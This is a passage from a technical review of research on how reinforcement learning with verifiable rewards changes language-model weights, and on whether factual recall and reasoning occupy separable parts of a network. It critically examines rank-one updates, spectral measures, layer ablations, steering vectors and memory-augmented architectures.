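- **Spectral shift:** the length of the change in the list of singular values, divided by the length of the original list.
- **Unchanged weights:** the share of individual weights whose stored value is exactly the same after training.
- **Overlap with "principal weights":** how often the changed weights are among the largest entries of a low-rank reconstruction of W₀.

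Rotation and spectral shift were small across the layers of the RLVR models and much larger after supervised fine-tuning. RLVR left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. In two models trained from the same 14-billion-parameter base, the figures were 68% for RLVR and 19% for supervised fine-tuning. The weights that RLVR changed overlapped with the principal weights less often than expected by chance.

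Part of this pattern follows from the size of the updates. Zhu and colleagues use a theorem that bounds the sine of the rotation angle by the largest singular value of ΔW divided by the gap between the last singular value inside the subspace and the first one outside it. In the example above, the bound is 0.1/2, so the directions can turn by at most about 2.9 degrees. A small update therefore can't rotate well-separated directions much, regardless of what the model learned. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that updates from supervised fine-tuning and distillation were 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning.

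Rounding may explain some of the rest. These models store weights in bfloat16, where a weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its size. Principal weights tend to be large, so they need larger updates to change. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the principal weights that were small in the original matrix, the overlap fell further, as expected if rounding were responsible. They argue that rounding only makes an existing bias visible, because the training software accumulates updates at higher precision. But they also found that most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate.

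A training experiment gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on which changes survive rounding. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, varying which of its weights could change. After 320 steps, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 57.4% with all weights trainable, 53.8% with only the principal half, and 55.4% with only the non-principal half. The two halves differed by less than two points, and training a random 74% of the weights did no better than training the non-principal half. RLVR can evidently work by changing either half.

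In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices of some attention heads without changing the model's function. In the rotated layers, the positions of the weights that training changed then matched those from an ordinary run no more often than chance. They take this as causal evidence that pretrained geometry steers the updates. However, a rotation moves the same function to different individual weights, so the positions would stop matching even if training made the same functional change in both models. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern depends on the coordinates, but not that the strength of a direction matters.

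Zhu and colleagues also discuss *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a Thinking Machines report that found even rank-one LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning. The report predicted further gains from PiSSA, a variant that starts from the strongest singular components of W₀. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, PiSSA brought no clear gain and often collapsed at high learning rates, which they attribute to forcing updates into the principal directions. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) compares PiSSA with OLoRA, which starts from the same subspace but leaves out the singular values. PiSSA's first update is larger by a factor of at least the smallest singular value it retains, and this scaling itself caused instability. The collapse therefore doesn't clearly show that updating in the principal directions is harmful.

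### A spectrum that can stay fixed

In July 2026, an overlapping team returned to the question in *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which measured how far each trained matrix was from the nearest matrix with exactly the original singular values. On average, this distance was about 2% of the length of ΔW for an RLVR model that had trained for over 3,000 steps, compared with 32% for the supervised fine-tuning that preceded it.

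A random update would also give a figure close to 2%, so the 2% is not evidence that training specifically preserves the singular values. When ΔW is written in the singular directions of W₀, only its diagonal entries change the singular values to first order, as in the small example. A d × d matrix has d diagonal entries out of d², so about 1/√d of a random update's length lies on the diagonal. The query matrices in this model have 1,536 rows and columns, which gives 2.6%.

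Zhu and colleagues make this correction with a measure that equals 1 for a random direction. Its average for each type of matrix was between 1.02 and 1.35 under RLVR, and between 89 and 1,364 under supervised fine-tuning. RLVR therefore showed no special tendency to preserve the spectrum, while supervised fine-tuning concentrated its changes in the singular values.

That contrast may have little to do with what the model learned. The supervised stage shrank the singular values substantially, and shrinking a whole matrix by a constant factor puts the entire change on the diagonal. For this model's square matrices, uniform shrinkage would score 1,536, the maximum. Weight decay can cause such shrinkage without teaching the model anything. The figures also come from one supervised stage, so they may reflect its training recipe.

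The next experiments in *ISO* are more informative because they test whether the small spectral changes matter. Restoring the original singular values in the trained model, while keeping its new singular directions, preserved most of the gain in reasoning. Putting the new singular values into the original model did not produce a comparable gain. Zhu and colleagues then trained models with the singular values fixed, so that only the directions could change. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 15.6% before training and slightly above the 44.8% from ordinary training. In a smaller model, allowing the singular values to change as well made almost no difference (29.6% against 29.4%).

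A model can therefore become far better at mathematical reasoning while every singular value in the trained matrices stays the same, so no spectral measure could distinguish the model before training from the model after it.

### One component per matrix

To test how much of ΔW a model needs, Cai and colleagues took the SVD of each matrix's ΔW, kept only the strongest component, and added it to the original weights. They report that this recovered an average of 99.17% of the trained model's reasoning performance for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more components.

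Cai and colleagues define this percentage as the rank-one model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, so it includes accuracy the model had before training. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the original model would already score 87.5% on this measure. A rank-one model that scored 99% would have an accuracy of 79.2%, which recovers 92% of the gain from training.

The method also scales the component up from its strength in the trained model, so that its overall size matches that of the full ΔW. Suppose ΔW has one singular value of 1 and a thousand of 0.1. Its size is √(1 + 1000 × 0.01), or about 3.3, so the method would multiply the strongest component by 3.3. Cai and colleagues found that performance peaked at about 0.7 times the full rescaling, which in this example would multiply the component by about 2.3.

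"Rank one" also applies to each matrix separately, so a model with 28 layers and seven weight matrices in each has 196 such components. Several components with large singular values, not only the strongest, improved reasoning substantially when Cai and colleagues added each one alone. They conclude that these components serve largely the same function, though they are orthogonal by construction.

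### What the rest of the update does

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested whether the discarded components are just noise. Every ten training steps, they replaced the accumulated ΔW with its strongest component and continued from there. They tried this "periodic rank-1 substitution" with a Qwen model on number puzzles and a Llama model on school mathematics. Compared with ordinary training, the models earned clearly lower rewards on the training problems but were only slightly less accurate on new ones. They infer that the discarded components mostly help the model fit its training problems.

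Those components still make up most of ΔW. The spectra that Ye and colleagues plotted have one large singular value, followed by a long tail that holds almost all the energy. *GeoRA* (2026) also reports a heavy-tailed spectrum for the full RLVR update, unlike that of random changes to a few weights, so the tail has structure of its own.

To see what the tail contributes, Ye and colleagues reduced five finished models to their rescaled rank-one updates and tested abilities other than mathematics. Each cell gives the score of the full model, then that of the rank-one version, in percent:

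| Model | Instruction following | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
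| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

The Qwen-based models lost about three points on general knowledge and about four on safety. Ye and colleagues conclude that the strongest component carries mathematical reasoning and the other components maintain everything else. On the face of it, this looks as if reasoning and knowledge are separate inside ΔW.

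A simpler and probably correct explanation is that the enlarged rank-one component disturbed general knowledge already stored in W₀, and that the rest of ΔW would normally have offset the disturbance. RLVR on mathematics problems did not teach the models this knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for the first model in the table, scored 74.6% on MMLU. The score was almost unchanged after full training, at 74.3%, but fell to 71.2% with the rank-one update alone. A useful control would be to add random rank-one updates of the same size and see whether they also lower the score by about three points.

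The same comparison weakens the claim about reasoning. The score on MMLU-Pro, which includes many questions that require working out an answer, rose from 45.0% to 52.9% with full training but only to 49.6% with the rank-one update, or 58% of the full gain. The table has no mathematics scores, so it can't show that these models kept their mathematical ability while losing the rest.

The Llama model is the exception, gaining about 6 points in knowledge and 21 in safety. Ye and colleagues note that it is the only one of the five not trained purely by RLVR, since it also had supervised fine-tuning before and after. Their explanation is that the supervised stages had damaged existing abilities and discarding most of ΔW undid some of the damage. Its instruction following still got worse, and they don't claim that its reasoning gains survived.

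Ye and colleagues also trained rank-one LoRA updates and compared them with the strongest component from full training. The cosine between the whole matrices was close to zero, though the output directions were more similar than the input directions. Nikolich and colleagues found the same asymmetry between training runs that produced the same skill. Ye and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts which outputs are more likely, which would make the output directions more consistent.

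### Do the strong directions matter after all?

A paper from July 2026 seems to contradict *The Path Not Taken*. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* proposes that the useful part of an RLVR update lies within the original model's strongest singular directions. Its method keeps the strongest k components of ΔW and projects the result onto the top k input and output directions of W₀. If the columns of U and V hold those directions, the projected update is

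UUᵀΔW VVᵀ = UMVᵀ, where M = UᵀΔW V.

M is a k × k matrix whose off-diagonal entries each connect one of the original input directions to a different output direction. The paper describes this as rewiring skills the model already has.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.7% before training and 40.3% after it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Keeping only 1% of the directions gave 40.2%. Using only the diagonal of M gave 30.7%, slightly worse than no training, while using only the off-diagonal entries gave 38.5%. This is consistent with *ISO*, which found that changing the strengths of existing components adds little.

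Other models needed more directions. A four-billion-parameter model needed 10% of the directions, and the projection still kept only about three-quarters of the model's gain on AIME 2025. A seven-billion-parameter model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning needed 30%. The researchers tried several shares, compared benchmark scores, and picked the smallest share that worked, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

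The conflict with *The Path Not Taken* arises partly because Zhu and colleagues measured where most of the changes are, whereas the rewiring paper tests which part of them is enough to raise the score. A small part of ΔW can have most of the effect if the layer's inputs lie mainly along that part's input directions. *ISO* also measured where the changes are, in a model trained to control robots. The best reconstruction of the change from 90% of the original input and output directions still left a median of 87% unexplained. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation first truncates each matrix at a fixed rank. Components just above and below the cutoff have nearly equal strengths, so a tiny update can swap them.

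The controls in the rewiring paper also weaken its claim about the strong directions. Adding the strongest 1% of ΔW without the projection worked about as well for single attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 75.5% on AIME 2025 without the projection and 75.2% with it. When the model had 32 attempts at each problem, the projection raised the share solved at least once from 86.7% to 93.3%, but that is only two more problems. The projection made a larger difference when the researchers combined a mathematics model with a programming model, raising accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36.3% to 43.4%.

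With its update projected onto random directions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.7%, keeping more than half the gain from full training. This is puzzling, since random subspaces with 1% of the directions on each side of the weight matrix should retain only about 1% of the update's length. Unless the researchers scaled up the projected update, a very small change in arbitrary directions had a large effect on the score.

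These experiments improved reasoning through principal weights, non-principal weights, the strongest component of ΔW, other components orthogonal to it, and a projection onto the strongest directions of W₀. It is more likely that many different small updates can bring out an ability the model already has than that reasoning is stored separately in each of these parts of the weights.

### Eliciting an ability and storing it

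Suppose a pretrained model can approach a problem in two ways. It guesses on 70% of attempts and succeeds 20% of the time, and it works step by step on the other 30% and succeeds 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%. If further training raises the share of step-by-step attempts to 95%, accuracy rises to 77%, although the model has become no better at either method. The update only has to change how often the model uses each method, which a single direction could do. The step-by-step method may use weights throughout the network that the update leaves unchanged.

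*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* gives a similar account of real training. It found that reinforcement learning changed how often the model used each reasoning pattern, mainly through a small number of critical tokens, while the patterns' success rates stayed relatively stable. Ye and colleagues likewise describe the strongest component as a switch that activates reasoning.

Giving a model many attempts at each problem can show what it was able to do before training. In the rewiring paper, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 80% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts before reinforcement learning and 77% afterwards, although its average accuracy rose by almost nine points. But on AIME 2025, the share solved at least once rose from 53% to 60%. These tests grade only the final answer, so some of the successes before training may have come from faulty reasoning.

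The amount of information in the rewards also limits what RLVR can store. One run in *The Path Not Taken* lasted 300 steps, with 256 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 1.2 million graded attempts. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, so the rewards carried at most about 1.2 million bits. By the capacity formula for associative memories, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can hold about 12 million. The rewards could not have specified a large body of new knowledge, but they could easily have specified a short general rule.

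The most direct objection to treating the update as the store of reasoning is that subtracting all of ΔW only restores the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already scored 31.7% on AIME 2024 at that point, so most of its ability to solve these problems does not depend on ΔW. A low-rank ΔW shows that the improvement is compact, but the ability the model already had could still be spread over every direction, including the ones that hold facts.

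Reinforcement learning does not always just elicit skills a model already has. The rewiring researchers found that a model trained for more than 4,000 steps scored about 43% on AIME 2024 with its update projected, compared with about 52% with the full update. Projection also worked less well for base models that learned programming directly through reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that these models had to learn new conventions, such as how a program should read input and format output. Another model had already learned such conventions through supervised fine-tuning on code, and projecting its later reinforcement learning update recovered the full performance. How much performance an update keeps after projection may therefore indicate how much of the update is new, but the test needs a reference model that already has the skill and does not show where that model stores it.

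## Evidence from layers, activations and models trained to forget facts

If reinforcement learning mostly elicits reasoning that a model acquired in pretraining, reasoning should depend on the same parts of the network before and after that training. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* by removing whole layers, without decomposing any matrices. Other researchers have compared recall and reasoning through a model's internal activations, or trained models to keep the two separate. These experiments provide less evidence about directions inside a weight matrix than spectral studies, but several tested recall and reasoning in the same model.

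### Layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal and colleagues set all the attention and feed-forward weights of one layer to zero, so that the layer added nothing to the residual stream, and retested the model. They repeated this for every layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested four versions of each model: pretrained only, instruction-tuned, trained on a stronger model's solutions, and trained with RLVR.

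Removing a single critical layer (layer 23 in Qwen, layer 15 or 18 in Llama) cut accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 60–80%. The critical layers were largely the same in all four versions. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10–30%. This range presumably excludes the first layer or two, without which the models could not write coherent text.

Nepal and colleagues found that removing critical layers lowered accuracy by 60–80% in mathematics and 10–30% in trivia, but this gap is poor evidence that mathematical reasoning is concentrated in a few layers while facts are spread over many. A mathematics problem takes many steps and a trivia question takes few, so equal damage to every step lowers accuracy more in mathematics. Suppose that removing a layer lowers the reliability of each step from 98% to 80%. Accuracy on one-step trivia questions then falls from 98% to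 80%, a relative drop of 18%. Accuracy on six-step problems falls from 0.98⁶ to 0.8⁶, or from 89% to 26%, a relative drop of 70%. Equal damage to both abilities would therefore produce roughly the pattern they found, although it would not explain why particular layers are critical for mathematics.

The curvature edit, which removed quite different parts of the weights, also hurt mathematics more than closed-book factual recall. Since mathematics was the more fragile ability in both experiments, together they do not show a double dissociation. Removing a layer removes all its matrices, so the layer-removal result cannot show whether recall and reasoning use different directions within one matrix.

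### Circuits for recall and for reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* reports the double dissociation that other studies lack. The researchers recorded which attention heads, hidden units and layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were more active on recall questions and which on reasoning questions. They then disabled each group:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
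|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

This would be the strongest evidence so far for a clean partition if a larger test gave the same result. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15% amounts to four or five questions. Some of the paired questions also differ in more than the need to reason. For example, "What is the capital of France?" requires a stored fact, while its partner states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The difference between the circuits might therefore reflect whether the prompt supplies the necessary facts rather than whether the question requires reasoning.

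The paper is also inconsistent about where the circuits lie. Its summary places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones, but the only layers it consistently classifies as specialised for reasoning are 1, 2 and 18. Layer 23, which Nepal and colleagues found critical for mathematics in the same family of models, is not among them. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so both could be right, but in that case different kinds of reasoning would depend on different layers.

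If reasoning and factual memory shared no hidden units, they would occupy orthogonal subspaces of the feed-forward layer's hidden space, because each unit has its own coordinate there. In the terms of the first section, this is output separation in the layer's first matrix and input separation in its second. The two sets of units could still read from and write to overlapping directions of the residual stream.

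### A direction that distinguishes the questions

Hong and colleagues, whose method of labelling questions appeared in the first section, looked for a difference in the residual stream itself. At each layer, they took the vector at the last token of every question, averaged it over reasoning questions and over memory questions, and subtracted:

r = (average for reasoning) − (average for memory)

In the middle layers, the two kinds of question mostly fell on opposite sides along r. In Llama3-8B, a question's position along r had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning it required.

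Almost any two groups of questions that differ systematically will have different averages, so the existence of r is not surprising. The causal test is more informative. Hong and colleagues added a multiple of r, written αr, to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered. They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions, and tuned its size on separate examples. Accuracy changed as follows, in percent:

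| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory part | PopQA (facts) | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and the gains on PopQA and GSM8K are small. Some scores before steering are also suspiciously low. OLMo2-7B scored 11.5% on GSM8K here, while an OLMo-2 model of the same size scored 67.5% in Merullo and colleagues' tests before the curvature edit. The prompts evidently kept these models well below their ability, so steering may have helped partly by getting them to answer in a usable form.

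In another test, Hong and colleagues took 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrongly and that lay on the side of r that didn't match their label. Steering them to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could only rise, because every answer started out wrong, and switching at random to one of the other nine options would get about 11% right.

Better evidence that r affects reasoning comes from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Suppressing r lowered accuracy more on these variants than on the originals, some of which the models may have memorised. Adding r helped on reasoning questions, while suppressing it steadily improved accuracy on the memory part of MMLU-Pro.

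That looks like a double dissociation, but it does not carry over to the weights. If a later matrix W reads the steered vector, its output is

W(h + αr) = Wh + αWr

apart from the effect of normalisation. The added term αWr is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. It can only shift the model towards one way of answering, by changing which hidden units become active and what later layers attend to. A model could have such a switch whether its facts and its reasoning used separate weights or the same ones. Ye and colleagues' description of the strongest RLVR component as a switch for reasoning has the same limit.

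The direction may also reflect the type of question more than any reasoning in progress. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct multiple-choice option from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On two knowledge benchmarks, the classifiers became increasingly accurate in the middle and late layers. On two reasoning benchmarks, the classifiers for Llama and OLMo models did little better than always choosing the most common option. So at the point where Hong and colleagues measured r, a model may already have retrieved a fact but not yet done most of its reasoning.

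Measurements at the last token can also be sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks differed in how many early-layer activations were near zero, but after they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the new ranking of benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the original. Hong and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this because it covers several formats, and both parts of MMLU-Pro use the same format.

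### One fact, several sets of parameters

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* makes it hard to keep treating recall as one ability that some set of weights might contain, as this report has done so far. The first section cited the paper for its finding that a fact can depend on different parameters in different question formats. The researchers first followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. If the model had a single store, a fact it could already retrieve in one format should be available in every other format it had learned to handle. The fact was unavailable in the other format in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

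They then searched four finished models for small sets of attention heads and hidden units that were tied to one fact in one format. An optimiser chose each set to meet three conditions:

1. Switching the set off makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
2. Restoring the set's normal activity recovers the answer when the prompt no longer names the subject.
3. Neither change affects the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

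On questions about countries' official languages, switching off a set of parameters in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on the set's target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and accuracy elsewhere by no more than 8%. The optimiser was designed to find selective sets, so finding them doesn't show that most of a fact's storage is selective. The researchers also acknowledge that other parameters may contribute to a fact in ways their method doesn't detect.

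Two of the formats were two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. Facts used in these questions also had their own parameters, and the parameters for facts used in the second step were the easiest of all to isolate. Factual storage is therefore at least partly organised by how the model has to use the fact. A subspace identified with direct questions could miss the parameters that supply the same facts during reasoning, and the model might still be able to reason with those facts after the subspace is removed.

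The boundary is even less clear when the model writes out its reasoning. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about landmarks, switching off the parameters for one format lowered accuracy in that format by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the set from another format that did the most damage lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% for answers after reasoning. Writing out steps seems to give the model other ways to reach a fact, and to make its answer depend on them.

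### Facts that appear only after reasoning

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning can help models recall facts even when there is nothing to work out. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. The models answered 2,000 factual questions, most of them simple, up to 100 times each. With reasoning on, they answered more questions correctly at least once, in some cases almost twice as many. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

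To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to match the length of the original reasoning. On one benchmark, single-attempt accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. On the other, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. A single "Let me think" helped less than the full-length filler, so switching to reasoning mode did not account for all of the gain. Additional passes through the same weights, without useful text, were enough to retrieve some facts.

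The content of the reasoning also mattered, especially over many attempts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning but the right one after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts like these from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain. Recalling false facts can also make the model less accurate. On the first benchmark, 41% of answers were correct when every intermediate fact was true, and 26% when at least one was false. Part of this gap probably arises because harder questions produce more of both kinds of error, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

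A failure to answer directly is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights. When an edit lowers a closed-book score, as the curvature edit did, the model may still be able to reach by reasoning the facts it no longer recalls directly. An edit that damaged the model's ability to write useful intermediate steps would also lower recall, even if it left every stored fact intact, so a subspace that served only reasoning would still affect scores on some factual tests.

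This evidence is compatible with recall and reasoning using separate directions, since two separate components can depend on each other's output. But even if their weights were separate, changing the weights for one could still affect performance on the other.

### Training a model to forget facts

Instead of looking for a separation in existing models, some researchers try to create one. Peng and colleagues, whose gradient measurement appeared in the first section, call their method "digital metabolism". It further trains a Qwen model of half a billion parameters with several objectives at once:

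- A small classifier tries to identify the fact from the activations in layer 20, and the model is trained to make it fail.
- The model receives a penalty for giving the correct answer when the prompt has no source text.
- It receives a reward for giving the correct answer when the prompt supplies one.
- A further term keeps its predictions close to those of the original model.

The experiment covered 15 pairs of cities and countries. After training, the model recalled none of the pairs without a source but answered every question when given a source. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, which is chance (one in 15). Training only on questions with a source left recall at 95%, so learning to use context did not by itself cause forgetting. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the facts may survive in other layers or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

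There is very little evidence that the method preserves or improves reasoning. Peng and colleagues present two GSM8K problems on which the retrained model set out its work under headings such as "Step 1". They report no accuracy score, and the original model had already solved both problems. They suggest that forgetting facts freed capacity for logic, but note that the change in style could have come from another part of the training.

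Freed capacity is not a plausible explanation at this scale. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the model could store about a billion bits. Choosing one country out of 200 takes fewer than 8 bits, so removing the 15 facts would free only about 115 bits.

### Models with a separate memory

A more direct approach is to build the separation into the model before pretraining. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University add a look-up table called Engram to a transformer. At each position, the model uses the last two or three tokens as an address and retrieves the vectors stored there. It compares these vectors with the residual stream, which reflects the wider context, and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1 so that irrelevant entries have little effect. It then adds the result to the residual stream.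 Only two of the model's 30 layers have this module.

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward blocks, or "experts". Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram model had fewer experts and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for its table. A larger Engram model had an 18.5-billion-parameter table.

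| Benchmark | Mainly tests | No table, % | Same size with table, % | Larger table, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Closed-book facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | Closed-book facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

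At equal size, the table helped reasoning on BBH more than it helped closed-book recall. Cheng and colleagues explain that ordinary models use their early layers to work out what phrases refer to, and that a table can supply much of this at once, leaving more layers for everything else. In an example they take from earlier work, a model needs about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to a particular person. Consistent with this explanation, the activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without a table.

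The table is addressed by two or three tokens, which suits names and set phrases. It can't by itself answer a question whose subject and relation are several words apart, so the rest of the model still has to select the right fact. The table therefore takes over word associations like those Chen and colleagues attribute to feed-forward layers, and the comparison doesn't show how much other factual knowledge moved out of the transformer. In smaller models, performance was best when the table received 20–25% of the parameters not active for a given token, and larger shares made it worse.

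Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, separate the two abilities further, by using two models. One is an ordinary language model with frozen weights. The other, the "memory", learns to imitate a search through the training data for passages similar to the current one and the tokens that followed them. Both read the same prompt, and the system mixes their predictions:

p = (1 − α) · p_model + α · p_memory

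Adding a 6.9-billion-parameter memory to a 410-million-parameter model raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9% to 37.3%. Pythia-12B, which has more parameters than the smaller model and its memory combined, scored 37.2%.

The large memory started as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, a complete language model that scores 36.3% on the same benchmarks by itself. The combined system scores only one point higher, so the memory probably accounts for most of its performance, including any reasoning. The result therefore doesn't establish that a very small reasoner is enough if it has a large memory. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about reasoning at this scale. On LogiQA, a four-option logic test, none of the Pythia models from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters reached the 25% expected from guessing, with or without a memory of equal size.

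Wei and colleagues provide evidence that their training method strengthens memory in particular. They trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same biology data with the same amount of computation. The model trained as a memory completed hidden phrases from that data exactly 56.5% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the model trained in the ordinary way. The first model therefore stores the data better, but this doesn't mean it has no reasoning ability.

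Limited memory language models are designed to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Wei and colleagues describe the original version, in which developers mark facts in the training text as database look-ups and exclude the retrieved values from the training objective, so training does not reward the model for memorising them. *Co-LMLM* (2026) replaces the database with an index that has no fixed format, and the model learns during pretraining when and how to search it. Of the designs described here, this comes closest to removing facts while leaving the rest of the model intact, although it applies only to facts that the developers mark.

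### Engineered separation and the cognitive core

These systems show that training can move some factual work elsewhere, but they are weak evidence about ordinary models. Peng and colleagues rewarded their model for failing without a source and succeeding with one, so their results do little to support their claim that the separation of facts and logic is a fundamental property of optimisation. Ordinary pretraining has no such reward and usually rewards the opposite, since recalling a fact helps to predict the next token. The proof by Ghosal and colleagues about a simplified network also counts against the separation arising by itself.

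The Engram results suggest that in ordinary models, recognising names and reasoning about them compete for layers. They would compete even if they used orthogonal directions in every matrix, because a model cannot reason about Diana until it has worked out who the name refers to. An improvement in reasoning after adding a table is therefore not evidence for or against facts and reasoning sharing a subspace.

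Karpathy's "cognitive core" is a model stripped of knowledge but not of problem-solving. Developers can extract one from an existing model only if knowledge and problem-solving are separable in its weights. The best attempt so far, the curvature edit, left logic nearly intact but damaged arithmetic and removed only some of the facts. Building a new model does not require this separation, because developers can limit what it memorises during training. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a small recurrent model that does well on GSM8K and MATH without the broad factual training of larger models, and proposes combining such models with an external store of knowledge. It has not yet tested that combination, and the good mathematics scores could partly reflect practice on similar problems.

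A core would still need a fair amount of knowledge to interpret the question, identify what is missing and judge whether retrieved text is relevant. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that removing facts has another drawback, because related facts in the weights helped the models recall the one they needed. An external source could supply those related facts too, but only if the core had enough knowledge to search for them. Nobody has measured how much knowledge a model can lose before its reasoning suffers, and the amount probably differs between a logic puzzle, which supplies its premises, and a medical diagnosis, which depends on facts the patient doesn't mention.

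## What a measurement or proof of near-orthogonality requires

Extracting a cognitive core from an existing model would be easier if the weights for facts and the weights for reasoning were nearly orthogonal. But researchers can find near-orthogonality without learning much about a model, because some methods split any matrix into orthogonal parts, and almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to orthogonal.

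### Orthogonal by construction

As the first section explained, the singular components of any matrix are orthogonal by construction, and so are the parts that the curvature edit keeps and deletes. If Merullo and colleagues had picked the components to keep at random, the kept and deleted matrices would still have had a dot product of zero. Their finding is how differently the tasks respond to the deletion, not that the parts are orthogonal.

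*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) uses a decomposition with the same property. It compares models before and after further training and splits each change ΔW into three parts. "Reshaping" changes the strengths of the original singular components, and "rotation" connects the original input directions to different original output directions. "Routing" is whatever lies outside the original SVD, which can exist only in a rectangular matrix. The squared sizes of these parts always add up to the squared size of ΔW, whatever the model learned, so the study's informative results come from adding each part back to the original model separately.

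Orthogonality is a finding only if researchers estimate the two subspaces independently, one from factual questions and one from reasoning questions, so that nothing in the calculation forces them to be orthogonal. For example, researchers could find the main input directions for each set of questions, or they could train one copy of a model on new facts and another on reasoning and compare how the weights change.

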